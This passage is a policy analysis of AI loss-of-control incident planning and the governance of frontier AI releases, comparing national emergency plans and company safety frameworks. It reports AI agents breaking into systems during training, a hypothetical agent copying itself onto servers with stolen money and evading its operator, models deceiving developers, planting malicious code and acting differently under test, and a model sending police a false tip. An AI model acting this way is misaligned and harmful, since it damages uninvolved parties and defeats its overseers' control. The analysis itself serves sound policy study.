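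*AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) distinguishes cases where regaining control would be extremely costly from those where it would be impossible. No response can be planned for the impossible cases, so the useful work is to limit beforehand the systems that an AI could attack. Emergency plans matter for the costly cases. For example, if control could still be regained by cutting off a region's cloud computing for two days, someone would need the authority to accept that damage before the chance disappeared.

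### Proposals for Washington and Canberra

Wasil, Smith and colleagues (2024) made an early case for American emergency planning. They borrowed from counter-terrorism, cybersecurity and pandemic preparedness, fields in which experts routinely prepare for threats without knowing their exact form or timing. Pandemic planners, for example, can stockpile masks and decide who can close schools without knowing what the next virus will be. This answers the common objection that nobody can plan for loss of control because nobody knows what it will look like.

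The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, adapted a similar argument to the Trump administration's priorities. CNAS (2025) accepted the administration's preference for innovation over restrictive rules, but argued that this did not remove the need to assess and prepare for risks. Because so much about the dangerous scenarios is uncertain, it favoured keeping policymakers informed and able to respond quickly.

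Grundy and Sadler want Australia to settle more in advance. They would add AI incidents to the national crisis framework as an explicit category, with a dedicated plan that covers:

- who joins the response, including AI companies, safety experts and data centre operators, whom officials should get to know beforehand
- what the government might ask for, such as restricting access to a model, rolling back a service or isolating affected systems
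- who can authorise each step, and what else would stop working as a result
- how to reach other governments, above all that of the United States

They also want regular exercises in which an AI incident spreads across several sectors, and a review of Australia's critical infrastructure law, which doesn't treat frontier AI computing as a distinct source of risk.

CNAS's approach and the Australian one have different weaknesses. A government that relies on awareness and speed can adapt to a surprise, but it can act quickly only if someone already has the authority to do so. In the Fable case, the US government moved fast and improvised badly. Detailed plans go out of date. A plan from early 2025 might have concentrated on the misuse of chatbots and included little on agents that break into websites during training. Australia would probably benefit most from writing the list of contacts and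 decision-makers first, because it goes out of date much more slowly than the list of threats.

*A proposal for an incident regime* (2025) concentrates on legal powers. Developers would have to notify a government agency within 24 hours of discovering an incident, and the agency could coordinate emergency containment. Afterwards, the agency could demand access to the model and documents to investigate the cause, and require every relevant developer to fix the same weakness. The proposal targets threats to national security, so the Medicare breach might not have qualified. If it had, OpenAI would have had to report it by about 13 August.

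Several developers had similar break-ins in 2026, and most learned about the others' incidents through news reports or voluntary disclosures. An agency with the last of those powers could have imposed requirements on every developer after an accident at one, which might have prevented some of the later break-ins.

### Whether existing plans are enough

Emergency planners have good reasons to avoid writing a new plan for every new danger. Responders need a chain of command, reliable information and a way to reach the public, whatever caused the crisis. If an AI agent shuts down the power grid, hospitals need the same generators as after a storm. Responders also perform best with procedures they use often, and a separate AI plan might go unread until an emergency.

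Australia's government has largely taken this view. Its National AI Plan, published in December 2025, committed it to handling AI incidents within the existing crisis framework. The rapid review found that AI would change the likelihood and severity of many hazards besides cyberattacks, and concluded that the agencies responsible for those hazards should reassess their plans. The Australian Signals Directorate's alert *Risks of AI misalignment to Australian organisations* gives advice on mitigation and likewise treats misbehaving AI as something ordinary cyber defenders can prepare for.

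The Medicare breach partly supports the government's position. The agent got in through an ordinary software weakness. Ordinary security staff confirmed it within a day of starting work, and an AI specialist would not have fixed the server any faster.

Grundy and Sadler object that many AI incidents aren't cyber incidents. Australia defines a cyber incident by its effect on the confidentiality, integrity or availability of systems or data. A model that helps someone make a biological weapon affects none of these, and a model that copies itself and evades its operator may not either. Officials who use the cyber plan for such cases may therefore put the wrong minister in charge and call the wrong people.

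The biological example is less persuasive than it looks. Health and security agencies already lead the response to biological attacks, whether the attacker learned the method from an AI model or a textbook. Existing plans lack only a way to stop the model from helping the next person. Self-copying is a much better example because no existing agency is responsible for dealing with it.

Suppose that Larkfield, the fictional developer, tells the Australian government that one of its own AI agents has copied itself onto rented servers in Sydney, Singapore and Oregon, and is paying for them with stolen money. The theft and any break-in make this a cyber incident, so the cyber plan would work reasonably well at first. The minister would take charge, the Signals Directorate would help find the Sydney servers, and the data centre would probably agree to disconnect them.

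By two o'clock the minister would face questions that the cyber plan wasn't written for. Can anyone test whether the agent has more copies, and who in the government is qualified to judge Larkfield's answer? Should Larkfield shut down its other agents, which use the same model and may behave the same way, even though thousands of Australian businesses rely on them? If the Sydney servers share equipment with a hospital's records system, who decides whether to cut the power? And if disconnecting one copy prompts the others to hide, who will coordinate the three governments so that they act at the same moment?

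A general plan could cover all of this if someone added the missing sections, so the disagreement is smaller than it first appears. Grundy and Sadler's AI plan would operate inside the national crisis framework and use its existing convening body, the National Coordination Mechanism. The government accepts that its procedures didn't recognise the June breach for what it was. But telling existing agencies to reassess their plans is unlikely to produce the missing sections, because each agency will look at its own hazard and none is responsible for an AI that nobody can switch off.

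A short AI plan would probably have helped in the week after OpenAI's email if it had required any report of an AI agent acting without authorisation to go to the National Cyber Security Coordinator and the AI Safety Institute the same day. They could then have known on 11 September, about eight days sooner. While Services Australia was still testing the server, they could have asked OpenAI what else its agents had done in Australia.

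### Emergencies that cross borders

Like most countries, Australia has no frontier AI developer, so in a serious incident it would depend on a foreign company and that company's government for information and for the ability to turn anything off. A national plan can specify whom to contact in Washington, but it can't require them to respond.

On 23 November 2026, UN Secretary-General António Guterres called on countries to develop a global framework for managing AI risks within a year, backed by independent oversight (Al Jazeera, *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year*, 2026). A year is very little time for such an agreement, and the Secretary-General can't compel governments to negotiate. The United States is the most important participant, and in 2026 its government preferred voluntary arrangements at home.

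Chatham House, a British think tank, suggests that international organisations could write crisis protocols within their existing mandates and use them without waiting for a treaty or a consensus among states. The Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulators, could extend its crisis arrangements to market shocks caused by AI, and the UN's technology office could develop a protocol for AI incidents that cross borders.

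These protocols could settle practical matters that went wrong in September, such as which office in each country receives urgent warnings and how soon someone has to reply. OpenAI sent its warning to Australia at 2:42 on a Thursday morning, and nobody read it until Friday afternoon. The protocols wouldn't let anyone order a developer to shut down a model.

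## What the cases share and where they differ

In most of the cases so far, the people who run a company also decide whether its models are safe enough. Others can advise or object, but few can stop them. The table compares nine cases using the same four questions.

| Case | Who can stop a model? | What written rule obliges them to act? | Which outsiders see the evidence? | What does ignoring the rule cost? |
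|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's safety committee | The committee can halt any release | None; members use their judgement | California's attorney general, in private meetings | California can take OpenAI to court |
| OpenAI's Astra models | Altman or his designee, subject to the committee | A Critical rating halts development until OpenAI specifies safeguards | Selected testers; the public sees summaries | A possible fine in California |
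| Anthropic | Executives; directors can overrule them | No firm rule for pausing alone since February 2026 | Evaluators working inside the company | A possible fine in California |
| Google, Meta and SpaceX | An unnamed body at Google, two officers at Meta, nobody named at SpaceX | Thresholds in words, which managers interpret | Outside testers, by invitation | A possible fine in California |
| American and British testing | Neither testing body; the US Commerce Department can use export controls | None | Government staff, if the developer agrees | Nothing |
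| White House accord | It gives nobody this power | Deadlines for audits and committees, but none for stopping | An auditor the company chooses | No penalty in the accord |
| California and New York | Neither state directly | Serious harm obliges the company to report | State officials, mostly in confidence | Up to $1 million, or $3 million for repeat violations in New York |
| European Union | The Commission can restrict or withdraw a model | The developer's own thresholds, which the AI Office can question | The AI Office | Up to 3% of turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
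| Australia's emergency arrangements | No clear power over a foreign developer | None specific to AI | Officials, once the developer tells them | Nothing yet; ministers plan penalties |

The EU comes closest to having a good answer in every column, but it has had the power to enforce these rules for only four months. The column on written rules is the weakest overall. Very few rules there require anyone to stop, and the firmest deadlines are for companies to report harm or set up a committee.

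### Executives decide and boards mostly review

OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta name the executives who approve releases, but Google and SpaceX don't identify who approves theirs. Stelling and colleagues point out that version 2.0 of Google's framework named three internal councils, which version 3.0 replaced with an "appropriate governance function". Reviewers for the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), which grades nine developers, couldn't tell which body at Google could halt a deployment without the executives' agreement.

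OpenAI's committee is the clear exception because it can halt a release that Altman has approved. Anthropic's directors can overrule executives, as boards ordinarily can, but under the company's policy they mostly learn about decisions after the executives have made them.

Version 3.2 of Anthropic's policy, from April 2026, makes an exception when executives want to go ahead largely because rivals already pose a similar or greater danger. Both the board and the trust must then explicitly approve the report that makes this argument. Requiring approval here is sensible, because "others are doing it anyway" is probably the easiest excuse for a company under commercial pressure. Neither body has publicly refused such a request. Anthropic updated the policy again on 26 May.

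### Outsiders often see the evidence late

Outside evaluators had much better access in 2026 than a year earlier, especially at Anthropic, but the timing of their tests was less impressive. OpenAI was the only company to tell the Future of Life Institute how its external tests relate to internal deployment, and it said that outsiders had finished testing only after "some period of broad internal use". By then, internal use could already have caused harm.

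AISI's work on GPT-6 Astra had a similar problem. The institute published its findings on 28 September, 25 days after the release. Jackson's *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call* (2026) reports that in simulations, Astra carried out attacks nobody had asked for, and did so more often than earlier OpenAI models. It invented identities to deceive software developers and sent malicious code to open-source projects. The model often seemed to know it was in a simulation, which makes the results harder to interpret, but it also attacked targets it had described as real. AISI may have warned OpenAI privately before the release, but it had no power to insist on a delay.

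Companies also keep some control over what outsiders can publish. None of the twelve frameworks that Stelling and colleagues studied commits the developer to letting external evaluators report without interference. Illinois has gone further than California and New York on outside scrutiny by requiring large developers to hire an independent auditor every year to check their compliance.

### Breaking a rule rarely costs much

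California's maximum fine for a violation is less than 0.2% of any large developer's annual revenue, and neither California nor the EU has publicly fined a large developer under these rules.

The US Federal Trade Commission could become a more serious threat. The morning after the White House accord, its chairman, Andrew Ferguson, revealed that the agency had been investigating several signatories for weeks over possible harm to consumers, as Austin reports in *AI Governance Is Being Decided Now* (2026).

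The heaviest sanction in any of the nine cases was the shutdown of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, yet no one has identified a published rule that Anthropic broke. Several companies missed their Seoul deadlines and faced no penalty. A company could reasonably conclude that displeasing the US government is a greater risk than breaking its written commitments.

### Where conduct and rules came apart

Companies were often more careful than their rules required when deciding whether to train or release a model. OpenAI paused training in July and September although its framework did not require it to, and it withheld GPT-6.1 Astra although the framework probably did not require that either. Anthropic kept Mythos Preview from the general public without any such requirement. Nine months after dropping its promise to pause, it also delayed training its next model.

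These delays also went beyond what the companies had said in public. Around the middle of 2026, both supported the option of slowing or pausing development, but only if rivals in several countries, including China, stopped at the same time under terms everyone could verify. The Future of Life Institute noted that neither had offered to move first. By December, each had unilaterally slowed some of its work.

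The companies' record is worse on testing and disclosure. OpenAI left gaps in the monitoring of its own experiments and waited four weeks to tell Australia about the Medicare breach. Google took four months to confirm publicly that Gemini had broken into three companies. xAI released Grok 4 without a safety report. Only some of these failures broke a promise, and in other cases no rule clearly covered what the company had done.

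One explanation is that companies get public credit for a pause, while careful containment is dull work that goes unnoticed until it fails. But the public record is also skewed, because companies announce their own restraint, while a release that executives should have delayed may leave no trace. The known cases therefore probably make release decisions look more cautious than they usually are.

### SaferAI's scores for twelve frameworks

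SaferAI, a nonprofit that specialises in risk management, has made the most detailed comparison of companies' written rules. Its researchers, Stelling and colleagues, assessed twelve frameworks as they stood in December 2025 against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria give equal weight to identifying risks, analysing them, reducing them and governing the whole process.

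The study scored each criterion from 0% for no mention to 100% for an exemplary commitment. A firm promise scored higher than a statement that the company "may consider" something. One researcher initially scored three of the subjects and another scored governance, then two more checked the scores for consistency. The study gives a quotation and reasons for every score, so readers can dispute individual scores.

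Overall scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. OpenAI scored 33%. The scores are low partly because the benchmark is deliberately demanding, and few young industries would do well when compared with nuclear power.

A more useful comparison is with what other AI companies have already promised. A company that copied the best existing provision on every criterion would score 54%, which Stelling and colleagues call the peer ceiling. The gap between the median score and the ceiling is widest in governance, at 20% against 75%. They suggest that this is mainly because AI companies haven't adopted practices that already exist elsewhere. Banks, for example, have had risk officers and internal auditors for decades. By contrast, nobody yet has a good method for stating how much catastrophic risk from AI is acceptable, and the ceiling for analysing risk is only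 39%.

The governance scores show what most frameworks lack:

- **Risk officers:** Eight of the twelve scored zero for having a dedicated executive. Only Anthropic, at 75%, described such a job in detail.
- **Internal audit:** Seven scored zero, including OpenAI and Meta. Microsoft did best with 50%.
- **Board committees:** OpenAI and Naver scored 90% for having a board committee that oversees risk. Anthropic scored 25%, and the other nine scored 10% or less.

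Most companies did much better at describing how they make decisions. Ten of the twelve scored at least 50% for their rules on whether to proceed with a model. So a typical framework explains how managers will decide but doesn't assign anyone independent to check them.

Naver gives its board one of the clearest roles in the industry, yet its framework scored only 10% overall, which shows the risk of relying on any single score. A board with the final say will struggle to use that power well if the rules give directors little information about the danger.

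### What the scores leave out

The study's biggest limitation is that it scores documents rather than conduct. xAI received 75%, a joint top score, for promising to disclose its risk assessments, although it had released Grok 4 without publishing any. The method could also underrate a careful company that writes little down. It gives credit for having a process without testing whether it is any good, so a developer can score well for defining a threshold that is far too high.

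SaferAI also helped G42 write its framework, which came third overall and second on governance. This is a conflict of interest, though the researchers disclose it and publish their reasoning, which makes the scores easier to check.

Four of the five best-known developers have replaced the versions that SaferAI scored:

| Developer | Version scored | What has changed since |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.2, May 2025 | Version 3.0 dropped the promise to pause alone, and several more versions followed |
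| Google | 3.0, September 2025 | Version 3.1 added a lower tier of thresholds and a short governance section |
| Meta | Frontier AI Framework | A new framework in April 2026 named the two officers who approve models |
| xAI | August 2025 | The June 2026 version has no numerical limits |
| OpenAI | 2, April 2025 | No change, though OpenAI added a second framework for legal compliance |

Meta would probably no longer score zero for having a risk officer, since it now has a Director of Alignment and Risk. xAI would probably lose much of its 75% score for protecting employees who report problems, because its latest version doesn't mention this. The study's general picture of governance has probably held up better than its scores for individual companies.

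### The AI Safety Index

The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns to reduce large-scale risks from technology, assesses companies' conduct as well as their documents. For the July 2026 edition of its index, seven experts graded nine companies using evidence on 37 indicators, from test results and safety frameworks to military work and the treatment of whistleblowers. Each expert chose how much weight to give each indicator, and the institute averaged their grades.

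No company did better than a C+. Of the eight companies with a grade in the previous edition, four did worse this time and only Meta improved. The table compares the index with SaferAI's results for the five companies that appear in both.

| Company | SaferAI, overall | SaferAI, governance | Index, overall | Index, safety framework |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% | 49% | C+ | B- |
| OpenAI | 33% | 35% | C | C+ |
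| Google DeepMind | 20% | 12% | C | C |
| Meta | 21% | 15% | D+ | C- |
| xAI | 16% | 16% | F | D |

(The index's text gives OpenAI a C+ overall. Its score of 2.28 is just short of the 2.3 that corresponds to that grade.)

Both sources rank Anthropic first and xAI last among these five. Their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks because the index used SaferAI's indicators and some of its evidence to grade safety frameworks. They disagree more about Google and Meta. SaferAI puts Meta slightly ahead because Meta's framework contained firmer commitments, while the index puts Google well ahead overall after taking into account Google's research and wider safety practices.

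Judging companies by their conduct changes some of the results. Meta's whistleblowing policy is reasonable on paper, for example, but reviewers marked the company down for enforcing an agreement that stopped a former employee from criticising it. The index still depends heavily on what companies choose to disclose and on the assumption that official reports are truthful.

It also partly reflects its publisher's views. For example, one indicator is whether a company endorsed a call to prohibit superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that it is safe. A reader who disagrees with that call may want to discount the indicator, though it is only one of 37.

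The index uses evidence up to 3 June 2026, before the break-in at Hugging Face and both of OpenAI's training pauses. For xAI, it used the August 2025 framework, which the company had already replaced in December 2025.

The reviewers mainly complained that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped promises to pause. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) interpreted this as voluntary safety rules eroding before governments had anything durable to replace them. Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist on the panel, went further, telling the Future of Life Institute that companies now plan to release systems "even if it's demonstrably unsafe to do so". OpenAI later decided to withhold GPT-6.1 Astra, which doesn't fit that description, but Russell is right that the written promises no longer rule out such releases.

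### The case for leaving decisions to developers

Developers build the models, run most of the tests and see how a model behaves long before anyone else. They can also act quickly on what they find. OpenAI announced new restrictions on Astra a day after concluding that it might be Critical, whereas the White House took two months to set up its voluntary testing process. Detailed laws, like detailed emergency plans, also go out of date.

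Lawmakers in California, New York and the EU also built on the voluntary safety frameworks that companies had started to write, as *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by the research organisation GovAI, points out. GovAI defends Anthropic's decision to loosen its policy, arguing that it is better for a company to be honest about its constraints than to make commitments it won't follow.

Rigid commitments can also distort the tests they rely on. If a score above a threshold triggers an expensive pause, the staff who interpret a borderline result have a reason to decide it falls below the threshold. A company that can respond in several ways has less reason to avoid finding out how dangerous its model is.

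The US government's behaviour is perhaps the best argument for letting executives decide for themselves, because they can then be more careful than the government wants. In the weeks before the accord, Trump threatened AI companies with "tremendous CRIMINAL and REGULATORY power" if they tried to slow development, according to Austin. If his administration had controlled releases, it might have pressed OpenAI to launch GPT-6.1 Astra.

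The cases support the argument about speed better than the one about knowledge. OpenAI's security team took almost eight weeks to discover the Medicare breach. Anthropic took two months to detect and report that Claude had sent the police a false tip. Both companies had far more information than any government, but they weren't checking the information that would have revealed these incidents.

Knowing a system well is a reason to run the tests, but it doesn't by itself give anyone the right to judge the results. For example, although drug companies know more about their new drugs than regulators do, regulators still decide whether the companies can sell them.

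Flexibility also let companies add safeguards or remove them. OpenAI added monitoring that its framework didn't mention, and xAI removed numerical limits without publicly explaining why. GovAI's point about honesty is fair, but the public faces the same risk whether a company admits it might not pause or promises to pause and then doesn't.

### The case for a public decision

The day after OpenAI withheld GPT-6.1 Astra, Jackson wrote in the AI policy publication Transformer that the company had probably made the right decision. The model was more likely than its predecessors to deceive and to exceed its instructions. But Jackson found it "incredibly worrying" that the decision was OpenAI's to make.

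His argument is mostly about incentives. OpenAI withheld the model just before its annual developer event, and some users promptly said they would switch to Anthropic. A company may be willing to lose customers once but not the next time. Even if OpenAI is always willing, Google, Meta and SpaceX are trying to catch up and have strong reasons to hurry. Defenders of self-policing have the most trouble answering this point, because one developer's restraint does little for public safety if its customers move to a less careful rival.

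The companies and agencies whose systems OpenAI's models broke into had not consented to take part in its experiments. Austin objects that nobody elected Altman, who has said that the world should "accept some bad things happening" in return for the technology's benefits and people's freedom to use it. In a poll Austin cites, 86% of Americans supported independent safety standards even if they slowed AI development. This suggests that most would like someone other than the companies to set the rules. It doesn't establish how many would accept a delay to a product they use, because people often support safety in the abstract.

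Governments have weakened the case for government oversight by their own conduct, including the improvised shutdown of Fable 5, the White House's secret testing rules, and Australia's slow response to the Medicare breach. How a public authority would work therefore matters a great deal. The Oversight Board, which reviews Meta's decisions about online content, also argues this in its open letter *Yes, AI Requires Independent Oversight, But We Have To Design It Right* (2026).

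None of these episodes tests Jackson's proposed framework, in which a government assesses models and decides whether they are safe enough to release. The shutdown of Fable 5 came after its release and followed no published standard. The EU's AI Office has the legal powers closest to those he proposes, though it doesn't approve each model in advance and has barely begun to enforce its rules.

### Where the two sides actually disagree

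Some developers want more government authority than the phrase "self-policing" suggests. Amodei wants the government to be able to block dangerous models, and OpenAI has asked California for a stronger law. At the same time, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google plan to coordinate pre-release testing and incident reporting through their own industry body, which Austin identifies as the Standards Authority for Frontier AI.

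Few people on either side want officials to take over the testing. They disagree mainly about whether a developer's decision to go ahead should be final. The answer depends on how competent and cautious the government would be. AISI's results on Astra suggest that a well-funded public body can find dangerous behaviour in a leading model, but political leaders may not want to act on such findings, as Trump's threat suggests.

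Giving a government the power to block a release, but not to order one, would remove part of that worry. Officials in a hurry could approve a model too easily, but the company could still hold it back. Officials could pressure the company in other ways, so it would need some protection from retaliation for being careful. They could also misuse the power to block, so they would need to publish their reasons and allow a quick appeal, which they did not do with Fable 5.
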